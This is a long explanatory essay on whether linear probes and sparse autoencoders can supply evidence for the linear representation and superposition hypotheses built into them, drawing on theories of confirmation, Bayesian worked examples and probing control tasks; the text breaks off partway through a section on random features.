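# Whether probes and sparse autoencoders can confirm the hypotheses they are built on

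## What do probes and sparse autoencoders take for granted?

Interpretability researchers use linear probes and sparse autoencoders to study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. They use probes to look for a property they can already name, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, and sparse autoencoders to look for properties that nobody has named in advance. Both tools have an assumption built into their formulas, which is roughly that a network represents each property it tracks along its own direction in a space of many dimensions. Researchers often cite good results from these tools as evidence for that assumption, but it is not obvious when this is justified.

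### Activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called the layer's activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small models whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries. A list of 512 numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space defines a fixed weighted sum of the entries.

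Studying the entries one at a time mostly fails, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two alternatives. A researcher can start with a concept and use a probe to search the activations for something that corresponds to it. Or a researcher can use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into parts, then work out what each part does.

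### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, without changing the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes that besides the network, the procedure needs the probe, a measure of performance, and a second dataset that pairs inputs with labels for the property. The score depends on all of these.

Sentiment makes a good example. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote short movie reviews from a template, filling the gaps either with positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or with negative ones ("horrible", "hated"). They had 85 adjectives and kept 30 of them for testing. They ran the reviews through a language model, recorded the activation *a* at the adjective, and fitted a logistic regression:

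p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·a))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *a*, and w·a is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training adjusts the weights until *p* is near 1 for the positive reviews and near 0 for the negative ones. (Many probes also add a constant to w·a. For a property with several values, such as part of speech, there is one weight vector per value.) The boundary between the two answers is the flat surface where w·a = 0, and *w* is at right angles to it. People call *w*, scaled to length 1, a "sentiment direction".

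Accuracy on the training words means little. An activation has far more entries than there were training adjectives, so some choice of weights would separate those adjectives under almost any labelling. Held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training, is the measure that matters. Tigges and colleagues held out the verbs as well as the 30 adjectives, and they also tested the direction on ordinary web text. For the tokens furthest along the direction at either end, the sign of their position matched GPT-4's judgement of positive or negative in 89% of cases, though a human checked GPT-4's labels only briefly.

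### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption, which Cunningham and colleagues state explicitly, that each activation is a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long, unknown list. The autoencoder is trained to recover that list from unlabeled activations alone.

Say the layer has *m* entries and the researcher chooses a dictionary of *n* vectors, with *n* larger than *m*. An encoder turns the activation *a* into *n* coefficients, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation *â* of the activation:

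c = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D c + b′ = b′ + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

*E* and *D* are matrices of learned numbers, *b* and *b′* are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns d₁ to dₙ of the decoder matrix are the dictionary. One unit of the autoencoder, that is, one coefficient together with its dictionary vector, is a latent. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖c‖₁

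The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second adds up the sizes of all the coefficients, so every active latent increases the loss, and λ sets the weight of this term. A common variant, the top-*k* autoencoder, omits the second term. Its encoder keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

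The design of a particular autoencoder can rest on further assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix, transposed, for the encoder and decoder, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the direction that defines it. They also fixed the length of the dictionary vectors. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller, without making the coefficients any sparser.

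A person, or now usually another language model, later names each latent by examining the texts on which it is active and proposing a description. One latent in the study responded to the letter W and words beginning with it. Another was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token, which fits that description. These units are called latents rather than features because a feature is a property that the network itself is supposed to represent, and a latent is only a candidate for one.

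### The two hypotheses

The view of networks behind both tools took its current form in Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If features with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on have the directions v₁, v₂ and so on, the activation is

a = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …

Only this last step has to be linear. Working out whether a review is sarcastic may take any amount of nonlinear computation, because the hypothesis concerns only how the activation represents the result. Elhage and colleagues expected a linear format because each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the entries it receives, so it can, in a single step, pick up a feature that lies along a direction.

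Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025, but its meaning varies. The survey separates a weak version, in which some features have a direction, from a strong one, in which all of them do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) words the strong version as "all or the vast majority". Versions also differ on whether a feature gets exactly one direction. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), the hypothesis historically included the claim that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines. Sharkey and colleagues describe a later reading that drops this claim and requires only that combining concepts amounts to adding their vectors and that a stronger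 concept means a longer vector, which allows a feature to fill a plane. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on the correct formulation.

The superposition hypothesis is the claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Features stored along these directions interfere, so when one is active, its neighbours seem slightly active too. If most features are absent from most inputs, the interference is rare enough to tolerate. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When features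 were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out by hand an even smaller case that matters for probes. They store two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive *h* is read as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. This goes wrong only when both features are active, because they then cancel out. If each is active independently on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in ten thousand, and the readout reproduces about 99% of the variation in each feature. A linear map can only multiply *h* by a number and add a constant, and the best one reproduces only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. Neither feature is fully linearly accessible,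 meaning readable with a linear map, even though both are stored linearly.

### Where the assumptions sit in the formulas

A structural constraint is an assumption about the network that is built into a tool's form or training loss. Probes and sparse autoencoders share only some of their structural constraints.

| Assumption | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear form | The prediction depends on the activation only through w·a | The copy of the activation is a weighted sum, D c + b′ |
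| One direction per feature | One weight vector *w* for a two-valued property | One coefficient and one dictionary vector per latent |
| Few features active at once | None | The penalty λ‖c‖₁, or the fixed number *k* |
| More features than dimensions | None | A dictionary larger than the layer, n > m |

In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) annotate the autoencoder's formula in much the same way, labeling the decoder's sum as linear representation and the oversized dictionary as superposition. In their version, superposition requires only that some function, linear or not, maps a longer list of features to the shorter activation. A network could therefore have either property without the other, but a sparse autoencoder has both built in.

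In the first row of the table, "linear" describes maps in two opposite directions. A sparse autoencoder's decoder maps features to activations, which is how Elhage and colleagues state the hypothesis, while a probe maps activations to a feature. The example with two features in one number shows that the map from features to activations can be perfectly linear even when the map from activations to a feature is not.

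Sparse autoencoders also make smaller assumptions. The encoder can use only one weighted sum and one threshold to determine whether a latent is active. ReLU also keeps coefficients from being negative, so each latent can push in only one direction. The sentiment axis of Tigges and colleagues runs from positive to negative, so a sparse autoencoder would need at least two latents to cover what their probe covers with a single vector.

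Training cannot change any of this. A top-k autoencoder returns *n* directions and at most *k* active latents per input, whatever activations a researcher feeds it. The data determine which directions these are and how much error remains.

### Constraint, test and working assumption

Take the sentence "sentiment is a direction". Researchers do at least three different things with it, sometimes in one paper.

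Researchers can use linearity as a constraint on the search. Tigges and colleagues looked for sentiment with five methods, including logistic regression and the difference between the average positive and average negative activations. All five return a single vector, so none could have found a curve or a plane. The cosine similarity between any two methods' vectors was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For a random direction, it stayed below 0.03. This agreement helps locate the direction, given that the search was limited to directions. Researchers can also impose the constraint without believing that the network represents the concept linearly. Lee, Canby and colleagues cite an earlier study of grammar, by Hewitt and Manning, that used a linear probe so that the probe would be too simple to learn grammar by itself.

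The sentence can be tested as a claim only if some possible result would count against sentiment being a direction. The weak hypothesis in its general form makes this hard because it covers only "some" features, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of them. As a remedy, the survey proposes specifying the model, layer, feature, dataset and tolerated error before asking whether a linear map succeeds.

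Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, come close to testing the sentence "sentiment is a direction" in this way. They took 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, and had GPT-4o write up each one with a good and a bad outcome in eight styles, from formal to child-friendly. In three models, they subtracted the activation for the bad outcome from the activation for the good one and averaged the results into a shared direction. On events left out of the average, the mean difference for each group of styles pointed almost exactly the same way, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. In single pairs of texts, though, the shared direction made up only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Some of the remainder presumably reflects different wording, which doesn't count against a sentiment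 direction, but the remainder also varied systematically with tone and audience. "Sentiment is a direction" can mean that positive and negative texts differ along a common direction, or that they differ only along that direction. The first claim could have failed this test but passed, while the second did badly.

The third use is as a working assumption. Tigges and colleagues added multiples of their sentiment direction to a model's activations as it wrote reviews, and the reviews became steadily more negative. Someone who only wants to steer a model's tone can assume that sentiment is a direction and judge the assumption by whether the steering works. Lee, Canby and colleagues list close to forty papers that use the linear representation hypothesis this way, to justify a method, and eleven that offer supporting examples. They argue that if the hypothesis failed for some model and feature,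 the observations in those papers would stand but the justification for the method would weaken. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition, too, is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful".

It is easy to confuse using an assumption to constrain a search with finding evidence for that assumption, because the vector found by the search is usually the one later cited as evidence. Theories of confirmation address when a result obtained this way can support the assumption behind it.

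### Four claims that a good fit might support

If a probe is accurate on held-out words, or an autoencoder rebuilds activations closely from a few latents, one might draw any of at least four conclusions.

1. The information is present. Something about the sentiment of the text can be recovered from the activation.
2. The information has the assumed form. Sentiment lies along a direction, as opposed to a curve, a region or some more tangled arrangement.
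3. The network uses it. The later layers rely on that direction when they produce the output.
4. All features have that form. What holds for sentiment holds for everything the network represents, or nearly everything.

A network can contain information without storing it in the form a method assumes. The survey by Lee, Canby and colleagues lists models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and one that stores a token's position in concentric layers. For a sparse autoencoder, the claim about form also requires that the dictionary contain the network's own directions, rather than another set that reconstructs the activations equally well. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on a six-level scale, give this claim its own level, above the claim that a feature's value can be read.

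A probe's score also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe after the network, and that the network's own task plays no part in the probe's score. In the terms of Lee, Canby and colleagues, the score concerns the formation of a representation, which is the path from input to activation, while a claim about use concerns the path from activation to output.

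The strong linear representation hypothesis is the claim that all features are represented as directions. Testing it requires a definition of "feature" that does not mention directions. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last one and called it slightly circular. If a feature is defined as whatever a sparse autoencoder finds, then every feature has a direction by definition, and no experiment could disprove the hypothesis.

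## When can a result obtained by assuming a hypothesis support it?

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether evidence that helped shape a theory can also support it. They say that a theory accommodates a result if its author built the theory around that result, and predicts a result if the theory yields it without having been built around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when it was accommodated.

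Probes and sparse autoencoders have this problem because training fits them to the data, so the data shape the hypothesis. They also have a second problem, because their structural constraints come from the hypothesis and fix the form of the result in advance. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

An invented example helps compare the philosophers' answers. A researcher trains a top-*k* autoencoder on activations with 512 entries, using a dictionary of 4,096 vectors and 32 active latents per activation. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that it reproduces, is 90%. The researcher chose in advance to represent every activation as a sum of at most 32 dictionary vectors. The hypothesis doesn't specify the entries of those vectors, so they are free parameters, which training sets from the data. There are 4,096 × 512 of them, or about 2.1 million.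 Does the 90% support the claim that the activations have this sparse linear form?

### Data that fixed the free parameters

The philosopher John Worrall would say that a probe's or sparse autoencoder's results cannot support the hypothesis it was built on, at least when those results come from the activations in its training set. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, explain his rule that data used to set a theory's free parameters support the resulting version of the theory over its other versions, but only if the general theory is right. Such data add no support to the general theory. Only data that were not used to set the parameters, which philosophers call use-novel, can do that. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, explicitly denies that the degree of confirmation depends on when the scientist learned of the data.

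The standard example is that planets sometimes seem to reverse course against the stars. Ptolemy's earth-centred theory could reproduce these reversals, but only after astronomers had used them to settle its details. In Copernicus's sun-centred theory, they follow from the basic geometry. On Worrall's rule, the reversals therefore support Copernicus's general theory and not Ptolemy's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* gives a later example from Colin Howson. Newton's theory of gravity can account for Mercury's orbit if one assumes that the sun is slightly flattened and chooses the amount of flattening to fit the orbit, while general relativity needs no such adjustment.

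The worry behind the rule is that it is too easy to make a hypothesis fit a known fact. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Worrall's complaint that one can work any core idea into a system with the right consequences. If having the right consequences were enough to support an idea, evidence could never favour one core idea over another.

If we assume that activations are sparse linear combinations of the dictionary's vectors, the training activations are evidence for these 4,096 vectors over other sets of 4,096. They are not evidence for or against the assumption itself. Activations held out of training can support it.

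Steele and Werndl show that the rule is right in some cases, using two formulas with three free parameters each:

z = ax + by + c

z = dx + ey² + f

Suppose measurements contain no error. Three observations then determine all the parameters (z is 6 at x = 1, y = 2; 8 at x = 2, y = 3; and 12 at x = 2, y = 4). Both formulas fit these observations perfectly, and if every version of each formula was equally probable at the start, neither formula has become more probable relative to the other. At x = 3, y = 4, the first formula gives 10 and the second about 11.1. A fourth observation of 10 there refutes the second formula and so confirms the first, which the three observations used for fitting did not do.

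When measurements contain error, this division of labour no longer holds. No observation refutes a version outright, so each observation both adjusts the parameters and bears on the choice between formulas. Steele and Werndl give the example of a 2007 climate study that used a record of humidity near the earth's surface from 1973 to 2003. Willett and colleagues, who ran the study, used the record to estimate how strongly humidity in their model responds to natural and to human influences, and neither range of plausible values included zero. They also concluded from the same record that natural influences alone could not explain the trend. Both Bayesian reasoning and ordinary hypothesis testing allow this double use of the data.

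The Bayesian reason is that a general form makes the data probable to the extent that its versions do, on average:

P(data | form) = sum over versions of P(data | version) × P(version | form)

The data used to fit a form's parameters can also support that form if this average is higher for it than for a rival form. The training activations could therefore favour sparse sums over, say, a form in which activations cluster around a limited number of points. But a score of 90% alone isn't enough to show this, since someone has to specify the rival and compare the averages.

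Gerhard Schurz has tried to defend Worrall's rule by limiting it to theories that can fit every possible set of data equally well. The autoencoder does not quite meet this condition, because it returns a dictionary for any activations but not always one that scores 90%. If the activations were noise spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, a dictionary with 32 active latents would score far below 90%. A score of 90% therefore rules out some possibilities, though perhaps only ones that nobody took seriously.

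### Overfitting and double dipping

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) see overfitting as a more specific danger of accommodation, because free parameters can fit accidents of the sample that won't recur. According to Steele and Werndl, they hold that data that shaped a model can still support it, and that using such data may even be an advantage, if one corrects for overfitting in some other way.

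Steele and Werndl's numerical example shows how a better fit can mislead and how cross-validation can correct for it. They fit six data points with the formula z = ax + by + c and with a simpler formula that leaves out *y*. Because it has an extra parameter, the longer formula can't fit worse, and its mean squared error is 84.8, against 86.3 for the simpler one. They then cross-validate by leaving out one point, fitting each formula to the other five, measuring how far its prediction misses the omitted point, and repeating this for every point. The average miss is 19.0 for the longer formula and 13.8 for the simpler one, so the extra parameter made predictions worse.

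Another method, the Akaike information criterion, leaves no data out. It adds a penalty for the number of parameters, which in this example is 1.5 for the longer formula and 0.67 for the shorter. The shorter formula again scores better, with 4.31 against 5.14 (lower is better). Both methods use all six points to fit the final formula and to choose between the formulas. The same data can therefore serve both purposes, provided that the score corrects for the reuse.

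Overfitting may be a small problem for the dictionary. If the researcher trains on 100 million activations, about four million free parameters, counting the encoder's, have to reproduce about 51 billion numbers, so the scores on training and held-out activations will probably be close. If they are, someone worried only about overfitting has little reason to treat the two scores differently, but under Worrall's rule, only the held-out score can support the form.

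Neuroscientists have a rule against a related mistake called double dipping, which is selecting part of the data because it shows an effect and then measuring the effect in the same data. Suppose a scan gives readings at 10,000 points in a brain, none of which responds to faces. Random variation will still make some points look responsive. If a researcher keeps the 1% of points with the highest readings, those readings will average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, but on a second scan the same points will average about zero. The remedy is to select the points using one scan and measure the effect using the other.

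Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with latents. Suppose someone searches a sparse autoencoder's 4,096 latents for the one that best tracks negation in 200 sentences, then reports its correlation with negation in the same sentences. Even if the latents vary independently and have nothing to do with negation, the best correlation will be around 0.25 by chance. Testing the chosen latent on new sentences would expose the mistake, because the correlation there would probably be close to zero.

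New data can't expose a mistake in the form, though, because the researcher applies the same form to it. An autoencoder also has an easier task on held-out data than a probe, because it must reproduce the activation it receives, constrained mainly by the limit of 32 latents, while a probe must predict a label that isn't in its input. A good held-out score shows that the dictionary generalizes to new activations from the same source, but many other ways of compressing activations would generalize too.

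### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo's account covers both double use of data and built-in assumptions. In Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, a hypothesis passes a severe test if two conditions hold:

1. The data fit the hypothesis.
2. If the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have produced a worse fit.

Reusing data is a problem only when it makes the second condition fail. Mayo describes a researcher who compares breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 factors and reports only the most striking difference, which is significant at the 0.05 level. For a single factor chosen beforehand, chance alone would produce such a result 5% of the time. With 20 factors, the probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The hypothesis fits the data, but the search would probably have found one that fits even if none of the differences were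 real.

Double use can also be harmless. *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014) describes how someone dented Mayo's 1976 Camaro. She looked for a car near the scene whose tail fin matched the dent, found one, and had the driver back into her car again. The fit was perfect, and there were silver paint chips on the fin. She used the dent both to find the suspect and as evidence against him, but a car that hadn't caused the dent would hardly have matched it so well.

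Hitchcock and Sober object that the severity criterion can't separate good cases from bad ones. They imagine Marsha, who measures her desk with a tape and reports 150 centimetres, give or take one. Whatever the desk's length, she would have reported some length that fitted her reading, which seems to make her test worthless. Mayo replies that the objection confuses the probability that Marsha reports some length, which is 1, with the probability that she reports a wrong one, which is very low, and that severity depends only on the second.

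An autoencoder always returns a dictionary, just as a flexible tape measure always returns a length. This is no objection to the particular dictionary or length returned. But the tape would return a length even if the edge of the desk were curved, so the length is no evidence that the edge is straight. Similarly, if activations have the sparse linear form, training could in principle be a reliable way to find the right vectors without testing whether the form holds. How severe the test is depends on how often activations without that form would also give a score of 90%.

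A severe test of one part of a theory is not a severe test of the rest. Mayo makes this point about the 1919 eclipse observations, which could test general relativity's claim about the deflection of light but not the whole theory. She also concedes that there is often no general way to calculate the probability researchers need to judge whether a test is severe.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, ask interpretability researchers to adopt this standard. Before trusting a method, researchers should ask how likely it is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is absent. The paper's running example is how a language model recalls facts. One hypothesis is that certain middle layers work as a lookup table. When "France" appears in the input, some vectors in a layer's weights respond to the word,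 and matching vectors raise the scores of related words such as "Paris". The observations this hypothesis predicts should at least differ from those expected from an untrained model. Researchers should also check whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same observations, and test their methods on systems whose design they already know. The last suggestion is probably the most useful for autoencoders, because researchers can use it to estimate a probability that Mayo's account requires but often can't supply.

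### Using a theory to calculate its own test

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour considered cases where a theory is used to process the evidence for it. He called his account bootstrapping. It allows a theory to be used to compute the quantities in a hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is part of that theory, as long as the same computation on different data could have contradicted the hypothesis.

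The gas law PV = kT, in which *k* is an unknown constant for a given sample of gas, can be tested using a value of *k* found by assuming the law. Suppose that the pressure *P* is 2, the volume *V* is 3 and the temperature *T* is 300, in suitable units. Assuming the law, *k* is 0.02. If the gas is then heated to 450 at the same volume, the law predicts a pressure of 3, so a reading of 2.5 would count against it.

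For the autoencoder, the training activations serve as the first measurement and determine the dictionary. For a new activation, the encoder calculates up to 32 coefficients under the assumption of the sparse linear form, and the decoder must reconstruct 512 entries from them. The reconstruction could be badly wrong, so Glymour's condition holds. If the researcher allowed 512 active latents and free choice of coefficients, the dictionary could reconstruct practically any activation exactly, and no activation could count against the form. Whether a constrained fit is a test therefore depends on details such as *k*, the number of latents allowed to be active.

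Glymour's condition is easy to meet because it requires only that a bad result be possible. Severity requires that a bad result be *probable* if the hypothesis is false. A score can meet Glymour's condition and still fall far short of severity.

Some borrowing from theory is unavoidable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders as its example of theory-ladenness, the idea that observations and their interpretation always depend on some theory. Besides assuming a sparse linear form, a researcher who chooses the top-*k* variant also assumes that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important, because the encoder discards the smaller coefficients. The paper also cites a general result that no method can separate the underlying factors in unlabeled data without some assumption about their structure.

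Every tool therefore makes assumptions, so relying on one isn't enough to discredit a result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give two reasons for choosing one assumption over another: it may suit the data, or it may lead to descriptions that people find easier to understand. The second reason can justify using a sparse dictionary, but it has no bearing on whether the network's own representations are sparse.

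### Where the verdicts differ

| What matters | 90% on training activations | 90% on held-out activations |
|---|---|---|
| Use-novelty | Supports this dictionary over others, but not the form | Can support the form |
| Overfitting | Counts after a correction for the number of parameters | Counts as it stands, as an estimate of accuracy on new activations |
| Comparison of structures | Supports the form if a rival form makes the data less probable | Same |
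| Severity | Supports the form if activations without it would probably score worse | Same |
| Bootstrapping | Tests the form only if the data exceed what is needed to determine the dictionary | Tests the form, because the error could have been large |

The accounts disagree most about the held-out score. On the use-novelty and bootstrapping accounts, it is the right kind of evidence, because the held-out activations weren't used to fix any of the vectors and could have fitted badly. On the accounts based on severity and the comparison of structures, holding data out isn't enough, because activations without the sparse linear form might have scored just as well. Steele and Werndl decline to say which theory of confirmation is correct. But when a tool has a hypothesis built in, comparing that hypothesis with other possibilities seems indispensable, because the tool makes the same assumption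 about fresh data.

### A Bayesian example

A calculation shows how much depends on that comparison. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a layer's activations have the sparse linear form, and suppose that a researcher gives it a probability of 0.5 before the experiment. If *H* is true, a good fit has a probability of 0.95. Let *q* be the probability of a good fit if *H* is false. By Bayes' theorem:

P(H | good fit) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × q)

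| *q*, the probability of a good fit if *H* is false | Probability of *H* after a good fit | Probability of *H* after a bad fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In all three rows, the fit is equally good and the hypothesis explains it equally well. When *q* is 0.9, the researcher learns almost nothing from success and would have learned more from failure. When *q* is 0.1, the same success is strong evidence. Mayo doesn't use the initial probability of 0.5, because severity assigns no probabilities to hypotheses, but her second condition also requires *q* to be low.

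Repeating a weak test adds only limited support for *H*. If ten networks all give good fits with *q* at 0.9, and the results are independent, the probability of *H* rises to about 0.63. A single good fit with *q* at 0.5 raises it slightly more. The ten results may well not be independent, because whatever makes the fit easy in one network probably makes it easy in the others.

Estimating *q* is also hard, because a hypothesis can be false in many ways. A network with random weights is one possible null model, a comparison case that lacks the structure of interest by construction. Suppose that such networks give a good fit only 10% of the time. The researcher might conclude that *q* is 0.1 and that *H* now has a probability of 0.90. But perhaps trained networks have clustered activations instead of sparse sums, and clustered activations give a good fit 90% of the time. If these are the only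 two ways for *H* to be false and they are equally probable, *q* is 0.5 and the probability of *H* is 0.66. To raise that probability, the researcher needs an experiment in which clustered activations would give a poor fit.

For every experiment with a probe or an autoencoder, then, the most important number is usually *q*, and published scores don't contain it.

### When the fit is bad

So far, the calculation has treated a bad fit as evidence against *H*, but a researcher can blame something else. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, a view philosophers call holism about testing. If a probe for sentiment scores no better than chance, sentiment may have no direction in that layer, or the labels may have been wrong, there may have been too few examples, or training may have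 stopped too early.

Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much a bad fit should count against the hypothesis and how much against the procedure. Suppose *H* still has a prior probability of 0.5 and *q* is still 0.1, but there is also a 30% chance that the procedure is faulty, in which case a good fit has a probability of 0.1 whether or not *H* is true. After a bad fit, the probability of *H* falls to about 0.25, and the probability that the procedure is faulty rises from 0.30 to about 0.45. If the researcher had already made sure that the procedure worked, the same bad fit would have reduced the probability of *H* to 0.05, so a bad fit is much more informative about *H* when the procedure has first been checked on a case with a known answer.

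Blaming the procedure for an unwelcome result is sometimes right. Mayo contrasts two ways of explaining away such a result. Immanuel Velikovsky believed that cataclysms had struck the ancient world, and when a culture that kept good records had no record of them, he blamed collective amnesia. He could have said this of any culture, whether or not it had forgotten anything. In 1919, some of the eclipse photographs seemed to contradict general relativity, and astronomers rejected them because the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. They could show the distortion by standard methods of analysing the plates, and the same methods could have shown that the mirror was not distorted. A researcher who blames the labels for a failed probe should likewise ask someone to check them who might find nothing wrong.

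It is already disputed whether autoencoders or an assumption behind them are to blame for feature splitting. When the dictionary is larger, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers tend to treat this as a defect because they assume that a network has one true decomposition, which a better tool would find. Without that assumption, dictionaries of different sizes may simply describe the same network at different levels of detail, as biologists describe both organs and cells. Observing splitting isn't enough to tell which view is right. Testing autoencoders on an artificial network with a known list of features would help. If latents split there too, splitting can occur even when a single correct list exists.

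## Does an accurate linear probe show that a network represents a property linearly?

An accurate linear probe supports the claim that a network represents a property along a direction only if the probe would probably have scored worse on a network that doesn't. It might have scored just as well on such a network by learning the property from its training labels, or because the layer has so many varied entries that a linear map could read almost any property from it. A probe can also do badly on a property that the network does store along a direction.

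### Control tasks

In the 2010s, many researchers used probes to study what language models had learned about grammar. Some of these probes were small neural networks, and if each activation identifies its word, a flexible probe might learn to label parts of speech itself rather than reveal what the model had learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure a probe's ability to do this.

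Their real task was to label every word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew one of the same 45 labels at random for each distinct word and attached it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence, and "ran" as an adjective. They drew the labels in roughly the proportions found in real text, so that common labels stayed common. Because the new labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

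selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

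All four probes did equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learned 92.8% of the random ones, so much of its accuracy on grammar could come from memorising words. Even the plain linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels, so making a probe linear doesn't by itself prevent memorising.

Hewitt and Liang also tested a network that kept ELMo's word vectors but had random weights in the layers that combine each word with its context. A linear probe on this network was 96.3% accurate, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Judging by accuracy alone, training those layers added almost nothing. Selectivity was 20.6 for the random-weight network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

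Critics soon questioned the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This makes the control task a poor imitation of a task about language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that a network can't contribute to the score on random labels. Its probe, which prompted a language model to do the task, reached 74.48% on random labels, although the study's other tests had ranked it as the most selective probe.

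Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

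According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This is too strong if it means that the network learned to represent the property, since the network with untrained upper layers had a selectivity of 20.6. Selectivity also doesn't measure the form of the representation. It compares a probe's accuracy on two sets of labels for one network, while a claim about form requires knowing how the same probe would score on a network that stores the property differently.

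### Why random features are enough

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) keep the labels but change the network. They argue that a linear probe can succeed on a sufficiently wide network with random weights, and that memorisation does not explain this success.

The argument rests on the theory of random features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht developed in 2007. In that theory, a feature is any number calculated from the input, whether or not it means anything. Let *x* be a picture and z(x) the horizontal position of an object in it. Each entry of the activation is ψ(x, ω), where ω stands for the random weights behind that entry. For a wide class of smooth properties, there are coefficients β(ω) such that

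z(x) = average over all ω of β(ω) ψ(x, ω)

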